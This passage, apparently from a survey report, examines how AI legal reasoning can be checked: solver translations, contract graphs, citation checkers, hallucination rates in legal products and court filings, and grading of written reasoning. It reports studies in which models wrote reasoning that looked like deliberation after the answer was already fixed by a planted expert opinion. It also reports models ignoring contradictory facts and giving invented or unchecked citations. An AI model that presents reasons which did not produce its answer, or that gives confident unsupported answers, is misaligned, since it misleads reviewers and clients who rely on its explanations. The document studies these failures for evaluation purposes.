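Such an answer may still be right. If the translation of clause 7 omits the premise that a backup is electronic information, Z3 returns "neutral", but a model can supply the premise itself and answer "entailed", which is scored as correct. This may be partly why reasoning over formulas scored higher than the solver in the main results. However, the formulas don't explain the model's answer, and a lawyer who approved them would be approving an argument that didn't produce it. Less often, in 0.7% to 4.4% of cases depending on the model, the solver correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model missed.

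The trace can show whether a product advertised as "formally verified" ran a solver, if it includes a span with the formulas submitted and the result returned.

### Rules that stay fixed when the facts change

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the law changes. The researchers used SARA, a set of small US tax cases. People had already written its statutes as rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, so the language model translated only the facts and the question. The researchers then changed numbers in the rules and the cases.

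On yes-or-no questions that required calculation, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% on the altered cases when it answered directly, but stayed at 95% when Prolog computed the answers. This is good evidence that the program's answers depend on the rules it is given. GPT-4o's accuracy, however, stayed at 80% when it answered directly and fell from 92% to 80% with Prolog. On questions without calculation, such as whether someone is a dependent, GPT-5 did better on its own, at 90% against 81%. The design also favors Prolog somewhat, because the researchers computed the right answers to the altered cases by running the same human-written rules, so a wrong answer caused by a mistake in those rules would have counted as correct.

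Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, had language models write the rules too. In their system, SOLAR, several model instances with separate roles read the tax statute, extract its concepts and rules, and combine them into one formal vocabulary. Another instance writes a program that calculates the tax. The system revises the vocabulary and the program until they give the correct answer for every training case. For each new case, a model expresses the facts in this vocabulary, a solver derives what follows from them, and the program calculates the tax. In one case, the solver derives from her husband's death and the home she maintains for their son that Alice is a "surviving spouse", a status that changes her tax rate.

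Models without reasoning training averaged 76.4% accuracy with SOLAR, compared with 18.8% when they answered directly and 58.3% when they wrote a new program for each case. An answer within 10% of the right tax counted as correct, a lenient standard for a tax return. The two reasoning models did worse with SOLAR than on their own. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 91.7% to 87.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 82.3% to 77.1%.

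The gain in accuracy has since become a weaker argument. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reports that three recent reasoning models answered over 90% of similar SARA cases correctly, by the same 10% standard, without any formal system. The best, GPT-5 mini, reached 96.7%.

However, those models often ignored contradictions in the facts. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately. When the researchers added a sentence saying the couple files jointly, GPT-5 mini still returned the original $6,621 without warning. The four most accurate models gave the original answer in 63% to 76% of such contradictory cases, although the instructions allowed them to return no answer. A solver could detect the conflict if the translation kept both statements and included a rule that a couple can't do both. A simpler remedy is to ask the model in a separate call only whether the facts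 are sufficient and consistent. When asked this way, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

### A contract as a graph

In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) describe a commercial system built by their company, Delos AI. A language model translates each contract once into a typed graph, a network of clauses and variables in which every variable has a declared type, such as a number or a date. The graph can contain sequences of steps, conditions, price brackets and formulas. When an invoice arrives, a small language model picks out the relevant clauses and passes the facts to an ordinary program, which runs the graph and records the condition or bracket that matched. If the parties amend a clause, the program uses the version in force on the date of the event.

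They compared the system with models that read the whole contract for every event. The test used 400 synthetic events, 100 for each of four real contracts, and the researchers coded the right answers separately from lawyers' interpretations:

| Contract | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Contract graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health plan | 91% | 73% | 69% | 100% |
| Energy supply | 99% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
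| Transport | 46% | 45% | 30% | 98% |
| Municipal fees | 95% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| Overall | 82.8% | 77.8% | 71.5% | 99.5% |

Most of GPT-5.2's errors came from the transport contract, which has 76 branches and price brackets. It averaged 95% on the other three contracts. The models rarely got the arithmetic wrong. In 71% of all errors they used the wrong value or condition, for instance by applying the rate for the wrong weight class. The graph might make a company with long rate tables much more accurate, but it would add little accuracy for contracts like the energy agreement.

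The graph system used about a tenth as many tokens as GPT-5.2 with reasoning (1.35 million against 13.44 million). It took 26.8 seconds per transport event, compared with about 164 seconds for the slower models. These figures cover only the processing of events, not the work of reviewing each translated contract. Sójka and Kowalczyk say that a baseline given only the relevant clauses would have been stronger.

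By design, the program that runs the graph always returns the same result for the same input, but the small model that chooses the clauses is not guaranteed to. Both of the system's errors came from this model, which once selected the wrong clause and once left out some of the facts. A trace of the calculation would show no mistake in either case, so a reviewer also has to check what the model sent to the program.

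### Judgment hidden in the translation

The main objection to all these systems is that they move the unexplained judgment into the translation. A solver can record every step from the formulas to the answer, but not why the model chose those formulas. An answer can therefore be based on a misreading of the contract even when its derivation is valid and the log is faithful.

SOLAR made such an error in a case where Alice earned $33,408 and could deduct four itemized amounts totaling $9,582. Its vocabulary had no term for itemized deductions, so the formal version included only her income and the fact that she was unmarried, and the system overestimated her tax. Every step in the log was a real step of the calculation. A reader could have noticed the missing deductions only by comparing the log with the original facts.

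Translations can also add content. Wang and colleagues found that the formal version of a clause requiring the return of materials on request included permissions and continuing obligations that appear nowhere in the clause. Some translation choices also have no obvious right answer. The transport contract described by Sójka and Kowalczyk has one rate for shipments "up to 0.5 ton" and another for those "between 0.5 and 0.75 ton", so a shipment of exactly half a ton fits both. The program rejects overlapping brackets, so the translation must assign that weight to one of them. If the choice is wrong, the system will misprice every half-ton shipment until someone corrects the graph.

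This repetition is also the best reply to the objection, because a lawyer can review a fixed translation once, while a model that rereads the contract may interpret it differently each time. In Sójka and Kowalczyk's process, automated checks catch faults such as overlapping brackets, test cases catch some misreadings, and a legal engineer then compares the result with the contract. They call the engineer's review mandatory in one place and recommended in another. The system needs it, since a misread clause can pass every type check.

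The review works only if the reviewer can read the translation. Language models can help by explaining code in plain words. *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025) shows this for Prolog rules and for contracts written as programs. Legal and technical experts assessed these explanations qualitatively, without numerical scores. But an explanation of a formula can be wrong, so the reviewer can't rely on it alone.

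A readable translation can still contain an error that nobody notices. In an example meant to demonstrate SOLAR's transparency, Alice earns $1,200 for work in jail and $5,320 after her release. The system records the first amount as "gross income" and the second as "adjusted gross income". This looks like a mistake, because in US tax law adjusted gross income is gross income minus certain deductions. It didn't affect her tax because her total income was below the standard deduction, but it could have if she had earned more.

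Wang and colleagues propose a way to narrow the review. When the solver returns "neutral", it could also find the smallest set of extra premises that would settle the question and put these to a lawyer. For clause 7, the lawyer would decide whether the other party has made a request and whether a backup counts as information held electronically. These are the right questions, and a lawyer could answer them in a minute. But this is still a proposal, and it can't help when the translation already includes the answer as an assumption.

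### Translating there and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automate part of the check. A model translates a rule into logic, the resulting formula back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then looks for a situation in which one of the two formulas is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. Otherwise, a model decides which translation went wrong and tries to repair it.

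They tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before repair, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the rule set. After up to three repairs, 78.9% to 85.7% passed. GPT-5.2 attributed almost every failure to the first translation. When Claude diagnosed the failures instead, the pass rates for GPT-5.2's translations rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

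Passing is useful evidence that a rule kept its meaning, but not proof. A separate small language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation and judged that about 16% of the passing rules had back-translations that contradicted the original or were unrelated to it. Rules that failed were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to have this problem. The small model also makes mistakes on legal text, so the 16% is a rough estimate.

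The check can't detect an error that remains when the formula is translated back into English and then into logic again. Suppose the first translation of clause 7 drops the condition about a request and produces "if electronic, then not keep". The back-translation reads, "The recipient may not keep electronic copies", and the second formula matches the first. The rule passes, although the company would now have to destroy its backup even if nobody had asked it to. The method also translates each rule separately, so it would not test whether clause 7 overrides clause 9. Rules with exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depend on another value were among those that repair most often failed to fix, and such rules are common in contracts.

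### Terms like "reasonable"

Even a correct translation leaves open-textured terms undefined, because their meaning depends on the circumstances. Suppose the parties amend clause 7 to require destruction "within a reasonable time" after a request. A model can translate this as "if request and a reasonable time has passed, then not keep". The formula contains no test for whether a reasonable time has passed, so someone has to supply "true" or "false" before the solver can apply it.

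Sadowski and Chudziak give an example of a rule of this kind, under which an expense is deductible if it is a business expense and is "ordinary and necessary". The logic is trivial, and most disputes would be about whether an expense was ordinary and necessary. If a language model makes that judgment while translating the facts, the log will show a valid deduction from a premise that already assumes the answer to the disputed question. The experiments on hints and written reasoning apply to that judgment as much as to any other model answer.

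Sójka and Kowalczyk acknowledge that their system doesn't support standards such as "reasonable care", or rules that give way to exceptions, as many statutory rules do. It suits prices, dates and eligibility conditions, where the parties have already agreed on the numbers. A company could make "a reasonable time" for erasing backups computable by replacing it with 30 days, but the contract doesn't contain that limit, and the company's program would then treat every backup alike. On day 35 the program would report a breach, while a court might accept the delay because the backup was on tapes that took six weeks to erase.

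## Citation checks in benchmarks, legal products and court filings

A solver does not check its premises, so someone has to confirm that clause 9 contains the time limit. When a premise comes from a statute or precedent, lawyers confirm it by looking up the citation. This is the most common check on legal text from a language model, and software can now do part of it.

### Four questions about a citation

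A citation to a US case contains several facts that a program can check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 in a series of law reports, the cited passage is on page 767, and the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993.

A program checks whether a cited case exists by looking up its volume and page in a database. It also has to compare the cited name with the name of the case found there, because a model can give an invented case the volume and page of a real one. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that location is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. If the lookup finds nothing, the citation may be false or the database may be incomplete.

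A real source may no longer be good law, because a later court can overrule a decision and a legislature can amend a statute. In one answer shown in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant, applied the "undue burden" standard from the abortion case *Casey*. *Casey* did set that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. Commercial legal databases track later decisions and can warn the reader. CourtListener, the free database that Liu and colleagues used, has no such information. Even with a warning, it may be unclear whether the cited point is still good law, since a later court can reject one part of a decision and leave the rest standing.

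A citation check can also test whether the cited passage supports the claim. A simple program can compare a quotation with the original, but checking a paraphrase requires reading the decision. In a brief in the Pennsylvania case Jakes v. Youngblood, the defendant's lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a real decision from 2007, as requiring plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. According to Liu and colleagues, the decision contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint. A database lookup would have confirmed the citation, because the name, volume and page all belong to the same case.

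Finally, the authority has to govern the case at hand. Software can compare courts and dates, so it can detect that a Kansas decision doesn't bind a court in Utah. It can't as easily determine whether the facts of the two cases are close enough. Suppose a court has held that a company breached a confidentiality agreement by keeping a backup. That agreement required the company to "destroy all copies" when the project ended, whereas Clause 9 only limits how long the recipient may "hold" the information. No database records whether this difference in wording matters, so a lawyer has to decide.

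### Citing cases from memory

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested how well 21 models handle citations without a search tool, using 23,646 test items built from 1,000 US court opinions. In the hardest task, a model receives a lawyer's question and has to list the authorities that the original court cited. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100. No model reached 7 on a similar task that supplied part of the list.

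F1 combines the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list with the share of the list that the model found. A real and relevant case counts as an error if the court didn't cite it, so these scores don't mean that 93% of the citations were false. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other authorities could be relevant. The models also had only 400 tokens for each answer, while some lists contain more than a dozen cases. The result shows that models can't reconstruct a particular court's list from memory, a task that few lawyers could do.

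More worryingly, the models seldom declined to answer when they could not identify the right case. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific case or citation. Chen and colleagues then told three models not to guess if they were uncertain. The share of low-scoring answers with a specific authority fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 98.3% for Mistral-7B. Accuracy stayed near zero for all three.

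When models had to identify the case behind an anonymized description, most scored around 40. The grading rules give 2 points out of 5, or 40%, for naming the wrong case, so a model that named the wrong case every time would score about the same as most others. GPT-5 mini did much better, at 74. The grading may also contain mistakes, since a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 53, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.

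Models scored between 67 and 96 when asked whether a given case was the right authority, and Chen and colleagues conclude that verifying a citation is easier than producing one. That is plausible, but a model can answer their published example by noticing that the case names differ, without knowing anything about either case. The example describes what the Utah Supreme Court held in a named probate case, then asks whether the lawyer can cite a different case, from Kansas, for the same principle.

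### Finding planted errors

Liu and colleagues gave models search tools and asked them to find errors, which is closer to how a law firm would use a citation checker. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 short descriptions, written by older language models, of what a case decided. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contained an error.

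They tested five models on 390 of these excerpts, using software that let each model search CourtListener and the web repeatedly. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Opus 4.8 model. The table gives the share of errors found by GPT-5, which found the most of the five, and by Claude Code:

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
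| The name and location belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation has altered words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors without search, far fewer than with it. Page numbers were the hardest part, partly because free copies of court opinions often lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

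The 83.2% for unsupported claims probably overstates how well GPT-5 would catch a case like Blackwell. Of the 416 unsupported claims in the full dataset, 258 seem to come from the 300 statements by older models, only 42 of which were right. A checker could do well on those 300 by flagging every statement. Most claims in a competent brief are right, and the wrong ones may be subtly wrong.

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of its flags pointed to a real error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code, which therefore had the better F1 score (68.8% against 55.0%). Both would probably do worse on ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. If 250 of 1,000 citations were wrong, about the proportion in this benchmark, a checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound citations would raise 200 correct flags and about 38 false ones. If only 10 were wrong, it would raise 8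 correct flags and about 50 false ones, and a lawyer would have to check all 58.

Length is another obstacle. GPT-5 used all 30 of its allowed steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, although a typical excerpt has only two citations. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. Still, the checks found over ten mistakes that people had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for "Plyler v. Doe", so the tool is useful even if it can't replace lawyers.

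### Error rates from an incomplete database

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. The better systems checked other sources before flagging a citation. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations this way, for example by finding a later court filing that cited the same case.

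Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, shows how much gaps in the database used to check citations can distort a reported error rate. He asked four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral's Pixtral Large, and Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite) 100 questions about Ukrainian law and looked up the statute articles they cited in a database of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. With an early version of the database, which held about 467,000 records of court citations, 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared to be false. When he checked the same answers against a version built ten weeks later, with 331 million records, the rates fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

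A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a database holds a share *p* of all court citations, chosen at random. If courts have cited an article *k* times, the chance that the database includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose that a model cites ten articles, all real and relevant, and that courts have cited eight of them 3,000 times each and the other two 100 times each.

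| | Database with 0.1% of citations | Database with 10% of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of including an article cited 3,000 times | 95.0% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance of including an article cited 100 times | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Expected matches out of ten | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| Reported share of false citations | 22% | 0% |

The model made no mistakes, but a check against the smaller database counts more than a fifth of its citations as false. The model would also rank below one that cited only famous articles.

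Ovcharov used the same formula to simulate smaller versions of his large database, and the simulated scores came within about two percentage points of the early results on average. This is good evidence that missing records explain most of the difference. But real gaps are less random than the simulated ones. For example, the early database lacked Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which cover customs offences, so it marked all six as false when one answer cited them.

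Ovcharov also compared the flagged articles with a separate register of legislation. The early database had flagged 54 different articles in answers from another system, and all 54 were real. The large database flagged only four articles in the answers of the four compared models. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was real, but no court decision in the database had cited it. He couldn't classify the last, which may have been repealed. If so, the model cited old law, and checking only whether an article exists can't distinguish that mistake from inventing one.

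With the large database, the four models' scores were too close to rank. Ovcharov concludes that checking whether citations exist is never both trustworthy and able to tell models apart. His 100 questions are too few to support that conclusion, as he partly concedes, because a larger test might separate the models. He sensibly recommends that anyone who publishes such an error rate also publish the size and date of the database behind it.

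### Legal research products

Legal research companies promised that their own large databases would keep false citations out of their AI products. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", where a hallucination is false content that a model makes up. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested such claims. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered the study design in advance, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

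By this definition, the products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, answered 42% accurately and had the highest hallucination rate of the legal tools. In one answer, it attributed a statement to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Another Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

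LexisNexis's slogan could be true and still be of little use to a lawyer. A "linked" citation shows that the cited document exists, but the answer about *Casey* could have included a working link and still have been wrong about the law.

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which had tested only one of its products, Ask Practical Law AI. In a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company said that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes and that the study should have tested Westlaw's tool. According to LawSites (2024), the researchers replied that the company had refused their repeated requests for access to that tool. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the updated study reported the 33% rate for the Westlaw tool.

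The company next replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Magesh and colleagues designed their questions to expose weaknesses, and customers may mostly ask easier ones. The 33% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user got a hallucinated answer in 2024. But outsiders can't judge the 90% without knowing which questions the company asked and how it graded the answers.

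The Stanford figures are more than two years old and describe products built on older models, but people still quote them as if they were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) gave the 17% to 33% range from the study's 2025 journal version as the rate at which legal research systems hallucinate.

More recent independent figures cover the general models behind ChatGPT, which many people without a lawyer use to write court documents. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then checked more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from a mid-2024 GPT-4o model and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, including less famous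 cases that take longer to check. These rates count only citations to cases that don't exist or have the wrong name, so a citation like the one to Blackwell would not have been counted as false.

Ovcharov provides 2026 data on LEX Chat, his own company's legal product, which searches Ukrainian court decisions before it answers. All the articles it cited were in the large database, but it cited none on 21 of the 100 questions, compared with 6 to 9 for the other models. He left it out of his comparison because its search index and the database come from the same court decisions, which makes matches more likely. A product can improve its citation score by citing less, so an evaluation should also report how often the product answers the question.

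### False citations in court records

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company's blog. The total had been 1,545 on June 4, according to the personal blog TinyApps (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). It grew by about five cases a day between those dates, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

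One of the more serious US cases is Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute in New York. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The brief also attributed quotations to the wrong source. When the court asked him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did the brief he proposed to file next. He said he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself.

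In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case. She wrote that the court did not oppose using AI for research and writing. Even on the lawyer's own account, he had broken the rules by submitting cases without reading them. On October 9 she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Eslinger (2026), in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, reports that the judge said he had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

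In that brief, 14 of the 60 cases were false, an error rate of 23%, but we can't apply that rate to briefs in general because this one attracted attention for being so bad. We can't calculate a general rate from Charlotin's total of 2,184 cases either, without knowing how many court filings people wrote with AI. The rate would be about 2% if there were 100,000 such filings and about 0.02% if there were 10 million.

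The total also misses many false citations, because Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Errors like the one about Blackwell are probably easier to miss than invented cases, because the name and number lead to a real decision. The total could be growing because more people use AI, because citations are getting worse, or because judges now know what to look for. The count is good evidence that sanctions have not ended the problem, but a client can't use it to estimate how likely a particular brief is to contain a false citation.

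Some courts now require citation checks. UNC Law Library quotes a new Florida rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could comply with that wording and still cite *Casey* for a standard that no longer applies.

### Authorities found after the answer

These checks can show whether an explanation is correct, but not whether it is faithful. The system in the backup example might answer "no" and then search the contract for support. Clause 9 would pass all four checks even though it had no part in producing the answer.

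If the product's trace shows that the search ran only after the model had answered, clause 9 did not cause the answer. But many products search before answering, and in those cases someone still has to run a counterfactual test on the clause.

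## Whether readers can judge reasoning from the text

Looking up clause 9 confirms only the quotation. A lawyer or a second language model usually checks the rest of the explanation by reading it. A careful reader can compare the argument with the contract and follow its logic, but it is much harder to tell from the text which sentences led the model to its answer.

### Measuring how much a step mattered

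*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences look like routine self-checking. The earlier one did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the later one uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

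They measured this by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before a given step and 50 times from just after it. The step's *advantage* is the share of continuations that reached the model's original answer with the step included, minus the share that did so without it. Suppose 30 of 50 continuations of the backup reasoning end in "no" when they start before the sentence about clause 9, and 48 of 50 do when they start after it. The advantage of that sentence is 0.96 − 0.60, or 0.36.

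If the true chance is near 50%, the difference between two estimates from fifty reruns each has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighboring steps with similar results, and called a step consequential only if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 points. When they split the reruns in half, 97% to 99% of the steps that met this criterion in one half also met it in the other, so the measure is stable.

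The data came from 180 mathematics questions, with ten responses to each from three small Qwen3 models. Only about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's responses were consequential. The share was lower when the researchers switched on the model's longer reasoning mode.

### What judges could tell from the text

Du and colleagues then asked four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to read the smallest model's reasoning and rate the importance of each step. They ranked the steps by each judge's ratings, took lists of different lengths from the top of the ranking, and averaged the share of steps in each list that were consequential. A random ranking scores about 0.02. A perfect judge would score only about 0.6, because the reruns are noisy. The best judge scored 0.065 on one set of questions and 0.080 on another.

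Training helped. The researchers trained versions of the same four models, which they call critics, on measured results from other responses. The critics did much better when the response they were reading had ended in a wrong answer:

| Result across both sets of questions | Responses with a wrong answer | Responses with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' ranking score | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
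| Best score the noise allows | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–72% | 8–29% |

Some of the success on wrong answers may have come from an easy clue. In those responses, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, as if the model had made it up at the end. A critic could learn to flag that step without understanding the mathematics.

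Readers can't determine a step's advantage from the text alone, because it depends on what the model would have written otherwise. Suppose another model answers "no" in all 50 continuations from the start. Its sentence about clause 9 has an advantage of 0, even if the wording is identical to that of the sentence with an advantage of 0.36.

But a step with an advantage of 0 can still be useful. Du and colleagues describe a strong model that evaluates a logical expression correctly every time. Working out one part of the expression is necessary, but it has no advantage because the model would always have done it. The measure identifies turning points, so a judge who misses those might still recognize the steps an argument needs.

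The judges were language models reading mathematics. Lawyers reading legal advice might do better, but they wouldn't have the reruns either. Turning points may become rarer as models improve. The share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest.

One of the experiments is closer to the remark "our counsel thinks we have to delete it". Du and colleagues took 100 posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers had clearly said yes. They added a sentence saying that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong. The smallest model agreed that the author was not in the wrong 37% of the time without the sentence and 95% with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

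When the prompt included the expert's opinion, the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote any reasons. It still wrote paragraphs weighing the author's intentions against the harm, which would look like ordinary deliberation to a reader. Even if the model had mentioned the expert, the reader could not assume that the rest of the reasoning had affected the answer.

### How far graders agree about legal answers

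Law professors judge whether an argument is good whenever they mark exams, but they often disagree. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which many markers regraded the same German law exam answers. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. *BenGER* (2026), another study of German exam cases, concludes that a legal grade is better treated as a range of plausible expert judgments than as a single truth.

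Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXam*, tested whether models can mark exam answers. They collected 2,841 open questions from exams at the University of Zurich, with reference answers by the professors. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the instructions for the model graders. Three models graded each answer and the lowest score counted, which limits generous marking and bias toward answers from a grader's own model family.

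To check the grading, three legal experts independently scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. Fan and colleagues then compared each expert's scores, and the model graders' scores, with the average of the other two experts. The model graders were closer to that average than the expert was on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert.

That result supports using the models to compare systems over many questions. It is weaker support for using them to judge a single piece of advice, because a grader can be close to the average on most answers and still miss a rare, serious error. Model and human scores also differed most on answers that divided the experts, where a reviewer would most want help.

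Results elsewhere vary widely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, includes a study of German criminal-law essays in which agreement between model and human grades was near zero or negative. The models in that study had a few graded examples but no rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain). In another study, the models had a sample solution and a grading scheme, and agreement reached 0.60 for criminal law and 0.91 for public law, where 1 is perfect. A written standard probably helps, although the studies also differed in other ways.

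Graders may also agree because they like the same writing. In *LAiW* (2023), an early Chinese benchmark, legal experts agreed more about answers to the public's legal questions than about judicial reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the experts judging the answers to the public more by fluency than by legal logic. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that readers checked the reasoning.

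Model graders can respond to more than fluency, however. Zubaer and colleagues gave three of them the reference solution to a case and a solution to a different case. The first scored 100 and the second scored 0. Both were expert legal writing, so the graders were responding to whether the text dealt with the case. A subtly wrong reading of clause 7 would be a harder test.

### Criteria written by lawyers

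The legal part of the Professional Reasoning Benchmark (*PRBench*; Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) breaks the grading into smaller decisions. The company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write the benchmark's questions and criteria in law and finance, and those who wrote the legal questions had law degrees. The 500 legal tasks have 9,092 criteria, typically 17 per task. Each criterion is a statement that is true or false of the answer, with a weight from −10 for a critical error to 10 for an essential point. Other experts checked the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them.

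Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* uses a language model, o4-mini, for grading. On 101 tasks from law and finance, the model's agreement with two experts averaged 80.2% (kappa 0.603), compared with 79.6% (kappa 0.589) between the experts. The model therefore grades about as consistently as a lawyer or financial expert would. But the experts disagreed on about one criterion in five, which would be three or four criteria in a typical legal task, even though the criteria had to be objective.

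The current legal scores, out of 100, come from that page and from Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.56 |
| Muse Spark Open | 59.76 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 58.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.60 |
| GPT-5 | 48.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.58 |

An answer loses points for leaving out useful extras as well as for errors, so a score of 48 doesn't mean that 52% of the answers were wrong. Even so, GPT-6 Astra does no better here than GPT-5, a much older model. It may not have improved at this kind of work, or it may write answers that match the criteria less well, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

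Scores are much higher on tests that don't grade the reasoning. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 88.56%, on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks scored by accuracy, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026). The two tests also differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how often a right answer comes with poor reasons. On LEXam's open questions, GPT-5 had the highest published score, 70.20 out of 100, but those results only cover models up to late 2025.

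Scores for written reasoning do reflect legal knowledge. Zubaer and colleagues had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 exam cases and, separately, recite statutes from memory. The opinions scored between 4.81 and 76.42 out of 100, and the models that recited best tended to write the best opinions (rank correlation 0.92). Giving seven of the models nearly all the statutes cited in the reference solutions raised their scores by only 2 to 6 points. Perhaps the better models also know how to apply a statute, and a model doesn't learn that from being given the text.

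### A high score for reasons that did nothing

Suppose lawyers write criteria for the backup question, with invented weights. One system explains in polished prose that the company may not keep the backup, because clause 9 ends its right to hold the information when the project ends and clause 7 doesn't apply until someone makes a request. Another writes, "Recipients usually have to destroy their copies, so the company may not keep this one."

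| Criterion | Weight | Polished explanation | Short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the company may not keep the backup | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cites the time limit in clause 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Notes that the project has ended | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Explains that clause 7 applies only after a request | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Suggests asking the other party for consent | 2 | 0 | 0 |
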